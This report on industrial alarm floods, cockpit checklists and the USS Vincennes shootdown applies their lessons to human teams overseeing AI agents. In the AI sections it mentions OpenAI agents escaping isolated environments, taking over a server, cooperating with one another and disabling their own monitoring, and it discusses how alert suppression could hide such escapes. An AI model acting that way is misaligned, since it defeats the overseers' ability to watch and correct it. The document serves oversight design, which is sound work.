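EEMUA 191, a British industry guide to alarm systems, describes 20 to 100 alarms in the ten minutes after an upset as "hard to cope with". It calls more than 100 "definitely excessive" and predicts that operators will then give up using the alarm system. Toledo's average was in the middle of the 20-to-100 range, and its peak was almost three times the upper limit.

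The alarm flood's effect on oversight is clearest in the six minutes between the drum's first alarm and the radio call. From 6:10 to 6:17, 55 alarms reached the console. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on an alarm for high flow from the gas plant to the mix drum, although the alarm's label identified the source of the liquid. That alarm sounded more often than any other in the 75 minutes before the fire, including 22 times in one minute at 6:30.

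The Board concludes that operators with fewer alarms might have found the source in time. This is plausible, since one board operator recalled feeling "very overwhelmed". But a board operator also told investigators that he had considered the events a "normal upset" and thought "we can get this". More time would have helped someone with that view only if he had also known how the gas plant could overflow, but the refinery had not taught its operators the lesson of 2019.

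### Alarm management, step by step

Much of today's guidance goes back to an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. After a thunderstorm disrupted the plant, hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was closed, although the control system showed it as open. The explosion injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators received 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before the explosion, a rate close to Toledo's peak. EEMUA, an association of companies that own industrial plants, published the first edition of its guide in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the international standard IEC 62682, which builds on it, in 2014.

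Under ISA-18.2, a plant first decides which alarms it needs. For each one, engineers ask what the operator is supposed to do when it sounds. They can move an alarm to another system if it only requires the operator to inform somebody else, and they can remove duplicates. But what looks like a duplicate in normal operation may be valuable in an emergency. At Toledo, for example, the difference between two level gauges on the same drum identified the liquid.

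The next step is to prioritize alarms and mark the critical ones with a colour or tone. This helps operators choose between alarms, but only if they have time to look at them. The first alarm for the mix drum had high priority and the matching colour, and the response still took six minutes.

Some alarms sound repeatedly because a reading hovers around its limit. Engineers can prevent this with a deadband, a margin that the reading must cross before the alarm resets. For example, an alarm set at 70 per cent with a deadband of three points resets only below 67. Engineers can also prevent repeats by requiring the reading to stay beyond the limit for a few seconds before the alarm sounds.

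In the 75 minutes before the fire, 203 sources produced 765 alarms, and the six most frequent alarms accounted for nearly half of them. The Board concludes that deadbands and delays would have made the flood more manageable. They would not have ended it, because even if each source had sounded only once, the console would have received 27 alarms every ten minutes. Delays also use up time that operators may need. The drum, for example, filled by 24 percentage points in under two minutes.

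Software can also suppress alarms that follow from a known cause. When a compressor stops, many readings downstream go out of range, and a single alarm can stand for all of them. The refinery's 2023 alarm policy allows this where the hidden alarms are irrelevant to the operator and hiding them cannot create a hazard, which is difficult to judge in advance. On the evening of the fire, the operators could reasonably have attributed most of the alarms to the upset in the crude tower, and the mix drum was filling because of what they had done to relieve that upset.

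Alarms can also change with the state of the plant. For instance, a unit that is shut down does not need most of its alarms. This method depends on an accurate description of the state. The refinery considered the gas plant "in bypass" while a path from its tower to the mix drum was open. A rule that silenced the alarms of a bypassed plant could have hidden the overflow from the start.

Operators at Toledo could shelve an alarm, which hides it temporarily, for up to 12 hours, though some alarms had shorter limits and others could not be shelved. At 6:06 p.m., a board operator shelved both high-level alarms for the gas plant's tower, which had first sounded 13 minutes earlier. The operators were filling the tower deliberately, so hiding the alarms made some sense. But the alarms were then hidden as the level became dangerous, and three minutes after they were shelved, the tower overflowed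 into the drum.

A configuration error, not a deliberate decision, had disabled the gas alarm in the control room, although the detector's reading still appeared there as a number. The reading passed the alarm limit at 6:30, 16 minutes before the ignition, and the detector's horn is audible in the recorded radio traffic. A plant that allows suppression therefore needs a current list of every alarm it has silenced, and someone has to compare that list with the alarms that are disabled in the software.

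None of these methods stops a vessel from overflowing if the operator misses the alarm. In 2016, the gas plant's designers deleted a planned function that would have closed the naphtha valve automatically when the tower was too full. That function would have been the kind of safe default that OpenAI now wants for its evaluations. After the fire, the new owner installed automatic draining for the mix drum and limited flow through the naphtha valve to about 10,000 barrels a day, roughly what the line to the flare system can carry.

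### Measuring floods

ISA-18.2 applies the one-per-cent target for time in flood to a period of at least 30 days. One per cent of 30 days is 7.2 hours, so a plant can meet the target even if one operator spends almost all of a seven-hour upset in a flood.

On 20 September, 68.75 per cent of ten-minute periods were in flood. If the other 29 days of the month had no floods, the monthly figure would be 2.3 per cent. The refinery had recorded 1.32 per cent in March 2022, so on a monthly chart September would have looked like a moderately bad month.

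The standard also recommends analysing the number of floods, their duration, the number of alarms in each and the peak rate, but it sets no targets for them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked the International Society of Automation, which publishes the standard, to add targets, including at least a peak rate above which a plant must improve its alarms. The Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) reports that the society intends to comply and has supplied a plan and a timetable. On 13 May 2025, the Board gave the recommendation the status "Open – Acceptable Response or Alternate Response", which means it had accepted the plan but the work was not finished.

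The refinery has moved faster. It now tracks flood measures daily as well as monthly, and its process control team reviews each case when a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* of 19 December 2024 closed this recommendation as acceptably fulfilled. It credits a review of the alarms with a significant improvement at the console involved in the fire, but gives no alarm rates to judge it by.

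The Board also recommended a clearer policy on employees' authority to stop unsafe work, with particular attention to alarm floods. It made no recommendations to BP because the company no longer operated the refinery (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2024).

### Which methods suit alerts from AI monitors

An organisation with AI monitors can adopt the first step almost unchanged. For each type of alert, it can write down what a reviewer should do and how quickly, and send alerts that require no action to a log. Prioritising alerts should also work, provided the priorities reflect possible harm rather than the monitor's stated confidence.

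Removing repeated alerts is harder. A plant alarm has a fixed label, so software recognises it when it recurs. An AI monitor may describe the same behaviour differently each time, so the software would have to group alerts by agent, run or machine. Grouping could then hide something new. At OpenAI, a single group for agents taking a hacking test would have included both a port sweep and the takeover of a server just over a week later.

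Suppressing alarms by cause or by state calls for the most caution. Engineers can trace on a drawing where naphtha might flow, but staff at the refinery still overlooked an open path. An AI agent can also find routes that nobody has mapped. A rule that silenced network alerts from supposedly isolated environments would have hidden the fact that OpenAI's agents had escaped.

Shelving could be useful if every shelved alert had an owner, a reason and a short time limit, and if nobody could shelve an escalation trigger. The monitored agents must not be able to shelve alerts either, because OpenAI's agents have disabled their own monitoring.

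The four flood measures also make sense for AI alerts. Some alerts take much longer to read than others, so a team could add up the minutes needed to read and handle the alerts arriving in each ten-minute period and compare the total with the reviewers' available time.

The alarm for disagreement between the two gauges is appealing for AI oversight because AI monitors can also contradict each other. At Toledo, engineers understood both instruments and could calculate how naphtha would affect them, so a disagreement had a definite meaning. Nobody can make the same calculation for two language models. A disagreement between AI monitors is therefore a reason to open the underlying log, but the team can't tell from the disagreement what they will find there.

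## Qantas Flight 32 and the checklist read aloud by two pilots

The crew at Toledo had no specific procedure for a drum that was too full, and nobody asked what liquid was in it. Airline pilots have written checklists for each phase of a flight and for many emergencies. Two pilots usually work through a checklist together, one reading it aloud and the other answering.

In the late 1980s, the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener told US accident investigators that he knew of no research on how to design such a checklist. He and Asaf Degani then studied the question for NASA. For *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), they observed 42 crews of one American airline on 72 flights, without telling the crews what they were looking for, and interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines.

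### Do, then verify, or read, then do

There are two main ways to use a checklist. In the first, the pilots set up the aircraft from memory, then take out the list. Pilot A reads out an item, such as "Flaps", the wing panels that give extra lift at low speed. Both pilots look at the flap setting. Pilot B says what it is, for example "Fifteen", and Pilot A reads the next item. Most people call this challenge-response, but Degani and Wiener prefer "challenge-verification-response", which includes the step where the pilots look. The pilots use the list to check what they did from memory, and they also check each other.

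The second method is the do-list. Pilot A reads out an item, and Pilot B moves the control and announces its new position. The pilots don't have to remember the procedure, which is useful if it is rare or complicated. But they go through the items only once, so if they lose their place and skip one, they can easily fail to notice.

The pilot who is not flying, whom airlines now call the pilot monitoring, normally reads the checklist. Some airlines let this pilot both read and answer during busy parts of the flight, which saves the other pilot work but means a second person no longer checks each item.

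A good answer to a checklist item gives the value the pilot sees. Degani and Wiener found many checklists that accepted "set" or "checked", which a pilot can say without looking. They quote a report from a tired crew who had left the landing speed in the autopilot before a take-off. When the item came up, the pilot saw an arrangement that looked normal and replied "checked and set". The crew noticed the mistake only once they were rolling down the runway. The pilot suggested that crews read out the number instead, which takes no longer.

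Interruptions are a problem with paper checklists because the paper does not show where the crew stopped. Some airlines require a pilot to call "hold" and name the item, but most of the pilots interviewed said they very rarely made the call. One American airline had its crews start again from the top, which Degani and Wiener consider reasonable only for short lists. Many pilots kept a thumb on the current line to keep their place.

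Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear power plants that being able to mark off items on a checklist cuts the share a person misses from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Some older airliners had 76 items to check before the first engine start of the day. If each miss were independent, a crew would have a 53 per cent chance of missing at least one of those items if it could not mark them off (1 − 0.99⁷⁶), and a 20 per cent chance if it could.

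### How pilots answer without looking

Some crews recited the list from memory. At night, pilots took out the card without turning on a light to read it. Others only touched the card. Pilots reading the list often kept their eyes on it instead of checking their colleague's answers. Pilots who were busy flying answered as soon as they heard the item. Some crews saved time by calling and answering several items together.

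Degani and Wiener explain this partly by expectation. A pilot who has seen the flap lever in the right place hundreds of times may "see" it there when it is not. Before a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988, a crew member called "flaps" and another gave the expected answer in less than a second, but the flaps were not extended.

Pilots can also fail to challenge a colleague who skips the whole checklist. Degani observed six crews on Boeing 757s, and two did not use the in-flight checklists on one leg of their trip. Both times, the captain was the pilot not flying, and the first officer made no comment. Degani and Wiener think the short flight, the end of the working day and a checklist short enough to memorise all contributed.

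Airlines address such silences through crew resource management, the practice of using all the people, information and equipment available to a crew. It includes a clear division of roles and a willingness among junior members to speak up. This can fail when a crew gets on too well. One captain whose crew took off with the flaps up admitted that he had become a little complacent because his first officer was so competent.

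### Five pilots and a burst engine

On 4 November 2010, about four minutes after Qantas Flight 32 took off from Singapore with 469 people on board, a turbine disc burst in one of the Airbus A380's four engines. Fragments cut through the left wing and the underside of the aircraft and damaged about 650 wires. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), lists no injuries among the passengers or crew.

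Two pilots can operate an A380, but this flight had five in the cockpit. Besides the captain and first officer, there was a second officer to relieve them, a captain training to assess other pilots, and a supervisor for that training. The captain flew the aircraft, mostly through the autopilot, and told the first officer to start working through the aircraft's messages.

These messages came from the electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM), which detects faults and displays a procedure for each, with the most urgent first. Pilots use each procedure as a do-list, which means the pilot who isn't flying reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it as done. For some steps, both pilots must identify the correct switch before either moves it.

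The crew later recalled 17 kinds of warning, several of which covered more than one message. The affected systems included the engines, hydraulics, electrical supply, flight controls, brakes and fuel. This was probably an alarm flood by the process-industry threshold, but ECAM queued the messages, so the first officer did not have to choose where to start. After the crew reset the fuel management system, some fuel procedures they had already completed reappeared.

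Because the aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, the crew decided to fly a holding pattern near the airport while they dealt with the messages, and they kept reviewing that decision. They asked air traffic control for about 30 minutes, but the initial procedures took about 50 minutes, according to the ATSB's narrative. The ATSB's more detailed reconstruction from recorded data shows the crew reaching the end of the ECAM list after 36 minutes and finishing all required actions within 73. They landed about an hour and three-quarters after the engine failed.

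The other three pilots took on work that would have distracted the first two. The second officer went into the cabin to inspect the damage. A passenger who was also a Qantas pilot used the tail camera view on the entertainment system to show him fuel leaking from the left wing. The supervisor and the captain shared the passenger announcements, and the additional pilots worked on the landing calculation.

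Even with the work divided, the pilots did not respond when cabin crew who had seen the damage tried to call the captain. They acknowledged a message from Qantas about the failures but had no time to answer it. The ATSB describes communication among the crew as rapid and thorough, which seems generous given the unanswered calls. It concludes that the captain and first officer would probably have responded similarly without the other three pilots, but might have needed longer.

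### When the crew questioned the aircraft

The first difficulty came when the pilots discharged a fire extinguisher into the damaged engine and got no confirmation that it had worked. They repeated the procedure, tried the second extinguisher twice with the same result, and then went on to the next step. This was sensible because more attempts would have used up time without giving them new information.

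About eight minutes after the first message, the crew saw a warning about the yellow hydraulic system. The damage was on the left, where the green system was, and the engines powering the yellow system were still running, so the pilots wondered whether ECAM was broken. They opened the display pages for the engines and the hydraulics, discussed what they saw, and decided that ECAM was probably working and that they should follow its procedures. Airbus later confirmed that every message the crew saw matched a real condition of the aircraft.

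The challenge led the pilots to follow the aircraft's original instruction, but now they had a reason to. The check was not fully independent, because the display pages also relied on the aircraft's sensors and wiring. It was still better than judging the warning by how plausible it sounded, which would have led them to dismiss a valid message.

The crew made the opposite decision about the fuel system. They had already begun one fuel transfer as part of the engine procedure. When more fuel messages appeared, they chose not to start another because they did not know whether the system was intact. At one point they left the fuel page open for eight minutes to work out what it meant. The damage found later supports their caution, since a tank was leaking and many pumps and valves had stopped working.

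The additional pilots entered nine failed systems and the maximum permitted landing weight into the landing software, which incorrectly returned no solution for the 4,000-metre runway. They then entered the actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, and the software predicted that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare.

A heavier aircraft should need more runway, but the software could calculate a longer distance for a lighter one because of how it applied a safety margin. At or below the maximum landing weight, it applied the margin once for each failed system, but above that weight it did so only once in total. If the margin were 5 per cent, applying it nine times would lengthen the distance by 55 per cent (1.05⁹ ≈ 1.55). The crew corrected an input and got a usable answer, but they could not have known from the display why the first attempt had failed. Airbus has since changed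 the software.

After landing, the pilots switched off the engines, but they had to rely on someone outside to tell them that engine 1 was still running. The fire commander asked them by radio to shut it down, and the first officer, going by the switch, replied honestly that they had already done so. The commander, who could see the engine, told him again that it was still running. The damage had cut the connections that should have stopped it, and firefighters finally stopped it with foam about three hours after the landing.

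No recording of the discussion about the yellow hydraulic system survives. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and it had overwritten that part of the flight by the time the emergency on the ground was over. The ATSB reconstructed the events from other data and the crew's memories. These sources show that the pilots stopped, checked and went on, but not who first raised the doubt or whether anyone found it hard to speak up.

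### One fault and three crews on the Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both aircraft, the left sensor gave a much higher reading than the right one for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Software called MCAS reacted to the false reading by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

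The same reading set off other warnings, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that the left and right instruments gave different airspeed and altitude readings. The pilots therefore had several apparent problems, and the NTSB lists no alert specific to the most dangerous one, the moving stabiliser.

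On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the first officer asked a controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. These checks were a reasonable way to settle a disagreement between two instruments, but they did not explain why the nose kept going down. Over six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew countered each push until the last few, which they did not fully correct.

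On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault. They noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself, and the captain used two switches to cut off its electric motor. Like the Qantas pilots, they tested their explanation before relying on it. The captain switched the motor back on, saw the problem return almost immediately, and cut it off again. The crew worked through three emergency checklists and finished the flight by adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

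A correct diagnosis was not always enough. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also discussed the cut-off switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already so badly out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Half a minute before the crash, the recorder registered the stabiliser moving electrically, which suggests that its power had been switched back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

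The MAX pilots also had much less time than the Qantas crew. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilots stopped correcting it. In five seconds, two people can just about exchange a short question and answer, but they cannot work through a checklist.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and respond immediately. In its simulator tests, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but left out the sensor fault, so the control column did not shake and no disagreement alerts appeared. Pilots in the air had to pick out the stabiliser problem from several others, which the simulator tests had not required.

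The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. One was for safety assessments to consider how all possible cockpit alerts affect pilots' recognition and response, as AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports. The NTSB also criticised FAA guidance for letting manufacturers make assumptions about pilots without giving clear direction on multiple alerts. It wanted better ways to test these assumptions, and diagnostic tools that show more clearly which failure indication matters most.

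The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports, and its chairman stressed that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions, so this was not a finding that they had failed. Alarm saturation has led crews of even very simple aeroplanes to pursue the wrong explanation, according to a comment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

### Why accidents cannot show how often challenges work

A mistake that a colleague corrects in time rarely leads to an accident, so a sample of accidents leaves out most of the cases in which challenging worked. Counting the accidents in which nobody challenged a mistake therefore doesn't measure how well challenging works.

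Suppose pilots make a dangerous mistake on 10,000 flights, and one in ten uncorrected mistakes causes a crash. If colleagues correct 99 per cent of the mistakes, the remaining 100 cause ten crashes. If they correct 90 per cent, the remaining 1,000 cause 100 crashes. In both cases, an investigator who looks only at the crashes will find that challenging failed every time.

Degani and Wiener chose not to analyze their accident reports statistically for a related reason. Most of the reports recorded the outcome but not the type of checklist error behind it. Degani and Wiener also used incident reports that pilots had sent to NASA voluntarily, which can illustrate a problem but can't show how common it is.

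Qantas Flight 32 has the opposite bias, since people cite it as an example of good teamwork partly because it ended well. To estimate a success rate, researchers need to know how many mistakes there were to correct. They can find out by watching ordinary flights or planting faults in a simulator, although pilots may be more careful when someone is watching. An AI oversight team could collect some of this evidence itself by recording every challenge, including those that turn out to be unnecessary, and by occasionally planting a known fault.

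### Using checklists for AI failures that nobody has seen before

The damage to the Qantas aircraft exceeded what the safety guidance for burst engines had modelled, and no single procedure covered it. The procedures for individual systems were still useful because the pilots could check them against other information and refuse a step that seemed unsafe. Emergency checklists may therefore help people oversee AI agents too, even though checklists are written for anticipated failures and agents can behave in ways their developers did not expect.

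ECAM was also more trustworthy than an AI monitor is likely to be. Its messages on that flight were all valid, and engineers had written the procedures in advance. If a language model writes both the warning and the recommended response during an incident, the team has less reason to follow the steps in order. It would be safer to have people approve the procedures beforehand and limit the AI monitor to suggesting which one applies.

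Routine checklists carry over better because they describe how a system should be set up, which doesn't require predicting how it will fail. OpenAI could not have listed everything its agents might do with a package server, but it knew they were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. Before the evaluations resumed on 7 July, one person could have asked, "Internet access?" and another could have answered, "Blocked. The test connection from the agents' machine failed at 14:10." The next item could have been messages between agents. Answering "Secured" to either item would have been uninformative, as "set" is in a cockpit.

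The team would need to check both an action and its effect. When Farid says "Stop agent four" in the server room example, Tom may press the button and truthfully report it while other processes the agent started keep running, just as the engine in Singapore kept running after the pilots had switched it off. Tom should therefore answer from a source that shows what is still running, preferably one that the agent cannot alter.

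Such a list has to be short. If reviewers go through 50 items before every run and nearly always find them in order, they will probably start reciting the answers, as the pilots did. Software can record where reviewers stopped when interrupted and remove much of the problem with paper, but it cannot make them look at each item before answering. A team could leave routine settings to automatic checks and use the spoken exchange only for the few items that would make a run dangerous if wrong.

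Pausing an AI evaluation, as OpenAI's planned 30-minute rule would require, is fairly close to flying a holding pattern because it gives the team time to read and discuss. A team overseeing a system that runs faster or cannot safely pause is in a position more like the MAX crews'.

Boeing's simulator tests are also a warning for anyone testing an oversight team. A reviewer who recognises a data theft from one clear alert may miss it among 39 others in the same ten minutes. A realistic drill would include every alert the fault would set off, including those from monitors that misidentify it.

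## Air defence crews: the USS Vincennes and the team-training experiments that followed

The Qantas pilots had time to fly a holding pattern while they worked out what was wrong. On 3 July 1988, the captain of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, had less than four minutes between hearing about an approaching aircraft and deciding to fire at it. The ship's computers showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members told the captain it was an Iranian fighter descending towards the ship. He launched two missiles, which destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

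The official US military inquiry report is Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). The investigators had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the aircraft's movements second by second. They relied mainly on statements and testimony to establish what people aboard the ship said to one another.

### How an airliner became an F-14

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. One of its two guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to keep the other pointed at the boats that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles in the combat information centre, where the crew tracked ships and aircraft. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. Flight 655 took off from there at 10:17 local time, 27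 minutes late, heading towards the ship.

Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Only military aircraft send Mode II codes, while both civilian and military aircraft send Mode III codes. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code throughout. But the crew member responsible for identifying aircraft saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

The crew member had selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, and for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept querying the area around the airport instead of following the aircraft. Fogarty thinks the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The crew member announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit, and someone labelled the aircraft "F-14" on a large screen.

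Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, sensibly queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III code. The label stayed on the screen, although this result should have weakened the identification. The result could not disprove the identification, because a fighter can also send Mode III.

### Recorded altitude and remembered altitude

The airliner climbed without interruption until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. Several crew members remembered something else.

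| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's data (feet) | What individual crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 feet |
| 20 | about 10,000 | The aircraft had begun to descend |
| 15 | about 11,000 | 11,000 feet (one operator); 7,700 feet (another) |
| 12 | 12,370 | It had dropped by 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 feet and falling; 7,800 feet |

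Some of these memories probably formed after the missiles hit. Thirty-three seconds after the impact, the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea. But the information coordinator testified that he had reported a declining altitude before the launch, and the captain's adviser on air defence testified that he had heard such reports and believed them.

The coordinator's console would have shown him a rising altitude. A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a story unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit it. Fogarty also offers a simpler possibility, that listeners mistook distance for altitude. The coordinator was calling out the distance at every opportunity, and if he said only "eleven", "ten" and "nine", they could have understood thousands of feet instead of miles. Any approaching aircraft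 would then have seemed to be diving. The coordinator might also have misread his console and swapped the two numbers himself.

If the listeners did mistake miles for feet, closed-loop communication might not have exposed the error, just as it didn't expose the misunderstanding at Toledo. To prevent this, the speaker has to name the quantity, as in "altitude twelve thousand, climbing". In the server room, "four" could also mean agent four, four minutes or four thousand records.

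The adviser did not check the reports on his own console, which was directly in front of him. He told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them", because he had worked with these people and knew they were reliable. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, and the captain was using his to follow the gunboats.

The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. That is enough time to look at a console, or to ask "Altitude, from your display?" and get an answer if the circuit is free.

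### Crowded circuits and two warnings

Net 15 was an internal voice circuit for the captain and the main coordinators, but people at six or more other stations were also talking on it or on its substitute, net 16. The crew had to switch between the two because the sound deteriorated. Fogarty found that crew members had trouble getting information across and did not always use the standard call-ups, which establish who is speaking to whom.

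Three other crew members supported the coordinator's report of a descent. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that it wasn't clear whether they had reached this conclusion independently. On a crowded circuit, people who repeat what they just heard can sound like additional witnesses. A coordinator could check by asking each of them, "Did you read that or hear it?"

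At least one officer on the Vincennes correctly suspected that the aircraft was a commercial airliner. About three minutes before the launch, he saw it slowly climbing, jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, to the captain and the adviser. The captain raised his hand to show he had heard, but nobody had to state the evidence for or against the warning. The released timeline, which is partly blacked out, has no entry for a second attempt.

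The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of its crew recalled recognising it as an airliner of the kind that carried pilgrims, and one said they had told the officer directing the ship's weapons. The officer did not remember this. The captain of the Sides also judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because it would not come close to his ship, and turned his attention elsewhere. The timeline doesn't show anyone passing either judgement to the Vincennes. The captain had assessed the danger to his own ship, which was not what his colleagues needed to know. OpenAI's responders did something similar when they repaired the compromised server but left the agents' cooperation unexplained.

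The American ships also broadcast nine warnings to the aircraft, five on a military distress frequency and four on the civilian one. The pilot never replied. He was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. Even if he had heard a warning, he might not have known it was for him, because the ships described the aircraft by details such as its course and speed. Fogarty recommended that ships also read out the aircraft's transponder code, which a pilot can recognise immediately.

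### What the reviewers and critics dispute

Fogarty concluded that the captain acted prudently on the information he received, but might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer data. The two senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the captain had other reasons for suspicion, such as the unanswered warnings.

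They also disagreed about the adviser. Crist issued him a letter of censure for not checking what he told the captain. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter because a crew can't double-check every piece of data in battle, and the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn. But Crowe also wrote that a senior air-defence officer should confirm important reports, particularly when they change the situation just before the captain fires. Any team under time pressure can't verify everything, so it should decide beforehand which few facts would change its decision and always verify those.

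Other accounts question the inquiry's broader description of the incident. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places the ship in Iranian territorial waters, although its crew said in radio warnings that it was in international waters. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the inquiry with Crowe's first public statements, which wrongly described the aircraft as diving and outside its air corridor. The Vincennes crew had themselves reported a descending aircraft after the launch, so the error persisted after the time pressure had ended.

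Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* noted that the blame fell on the sailors rather than on Aegis, the ship's combat system. A 1992 thesis listed in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655, July 3, 1988* looks for causes in organisation and context rather than stress. Fogarty's findings partly support this view. The captain had moved his best air-defence officer next to him as an adviser and left a less experienced one in the coordinator's post, which weakened a second check on the information. The adviser also had to report by radio to headquarters, which left him less time to assess the aircraft.

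### Shared mental models and implicit coordination

Fogarty recommended research into stress among the crews of modern warships. The Navy's programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, covered decision aids, displays and training. It examined how people decide when information is ambiguous and a mistake could be catastrophic, whereas earlier efforts had tried to give commanders more time by speeding up the flow of information.

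One of its central ideas was the shared mental model, which is the knowledge team members share about their task, their equipment and each other's jobs, so that they expect similar things. It lasts longer than situational awareness, which concerns what is happening now. If Ines knows that Farid must find out where the data is going before he can stop an agent, she has part of such a model even on a quiet night.

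With such a model, a team can use implicit coordination, in which members send information or help before anyone asks. Ines tells Farid the destination as soon as she finds it, whereas under explicit coordination she would look it up when he asked. Serfaty and Kleinman (1990), in *Adaption processes in team decisionmaking and coordination*, proposed that teams move from explicit to implicit coordination as their workload rises. Later military researchers often cite a 1999 article by Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty for the related idea that members of effective teams "push" information to teammates who would otherwise have to "pull" it.

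Researchers can measure this with an anticipation ratio, the number of messages that pass on information divided by the number that request it. But the ratio doesn't measure accuracy. The information coordinator on the Vincennes would have scored well whether or not his reports were accurate, because he pushed them to the captain's group at every opportunity, fearing that the group was forgetting the aircraft.

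### The training experiment

Alphatech, a research contractor, designed an experiment to test whether teams could learn these habits. It took place at the Naval Postgraduate School in California and a school for naval officers in Rhode Island. Green (1994), who participated in California as a student, describes that part of the experiment in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*.

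Thirty students formed six teams of five. A tactical action officer led each team, and the other four members filled specialist roles held by key crew on a real cruiser. The teams tracked simulated aircraft in the Gulf on networked computers that imitated an Aegis information centre. Many situations were ambiguous, and the teams often never learned an aircraft's intent.

All teams first received two hours of instruction on the equipment and played two practice scenarios. They then played one low-stress and one high-stress scenario while observers rated them. After the training stage, they played two more scenarios. The six teams were divided as follows:

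- two teams served as a control group;
- two learned to recognise stress in one another, offer help, anticipate what colleagues would need and redistribute work;
- two learned the same skills and also practised periodic situation updates.

In a periodic update, the leader briefly tells the team their view of the situation. The others then need to speak only if they know something relevant that differs from this view. For example, Farid might say, "I think agent four is stealing customer records. I will stop it in two minutes unless someone has evidence against that." Tom would then have to mention the backup, and Ines would learn that he disagreed with her.

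The researchers recorded the teams on audio and video. They collected observers' ratings of teamwork and performance, questionnaires, and the participants' own estimates of their workload. They also analysed how the teams communicated.

Green concluded that the training significantly improved performance but found no conclusive evidence that the level of stress affected it. His summary omits the size of the improvement. Alphatech's researchers reported a clearer result for this type of training, which helped most under high stress and markedly changed how teams communicated. These conclusions are compatible, because training can help more under stress even if stress has little effect on the average score.

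Six teams are very few, however. There are 15 ways to choose two teams out of six, so even if the training had no effect, the two control teams would come last by chance one time in 15. A simple ranking of the teams could therefore not reach the usual significance threshold of one in 20. The repeated scenarios gave Green more observations, but from the same six teams. The evidence for the updates is weaker still, because it compares two teams that used them with two that had received only the basic training, and chance alone would put both update teams on top one time in six.

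The ratings may also have favoured the trained teams, because an observer who knows that a team has learned to offer help may notice more offers of help. Students helped assess performance, and Green recommended looking into differences in scoring.

Periodic updates carry another risk. If members report only what differs from the leader's assessment, a silent member may agree, may not have looked or may be interpreting the evidence to fit that assessment. On the Vincennes, "F-14" was effectively the assessment on everyone's screen, and hardly anyone contradicted it. A leader can reduce this risk by stating the evidence and asking one named person to check the fact that matters most.

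### Debriefing and later studies

After an exercise, a team can improve its shared mental model through a structured debriefing, which researchers call guided team self-correction. The members go through what they said and did, identify where their expectations differed and agree on what to change. This suits AI oversight because the logs of a drill usually survive, so a team can check its memory against them. On the Vincennes, such a comparison showed that some of what the crew sincerely believed was wrong.

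A meta-analysis of cross-training, coordination training and guided self-correction found a significant but small-to-moderate improvement in team performance. The size of the improvement depended strongly on how much of each component the training contained. The US Army evaluated a programme for command posts that combined teaching, team exercises and performance feedback, and the trained group's teamwork ratings were 29 per cent higher than an untrained group's. That figure covers the whole programme, so it does not show how much the feedback contributed. Higher teamwork ratings also don't necessarily mean fewer wrong decisions.

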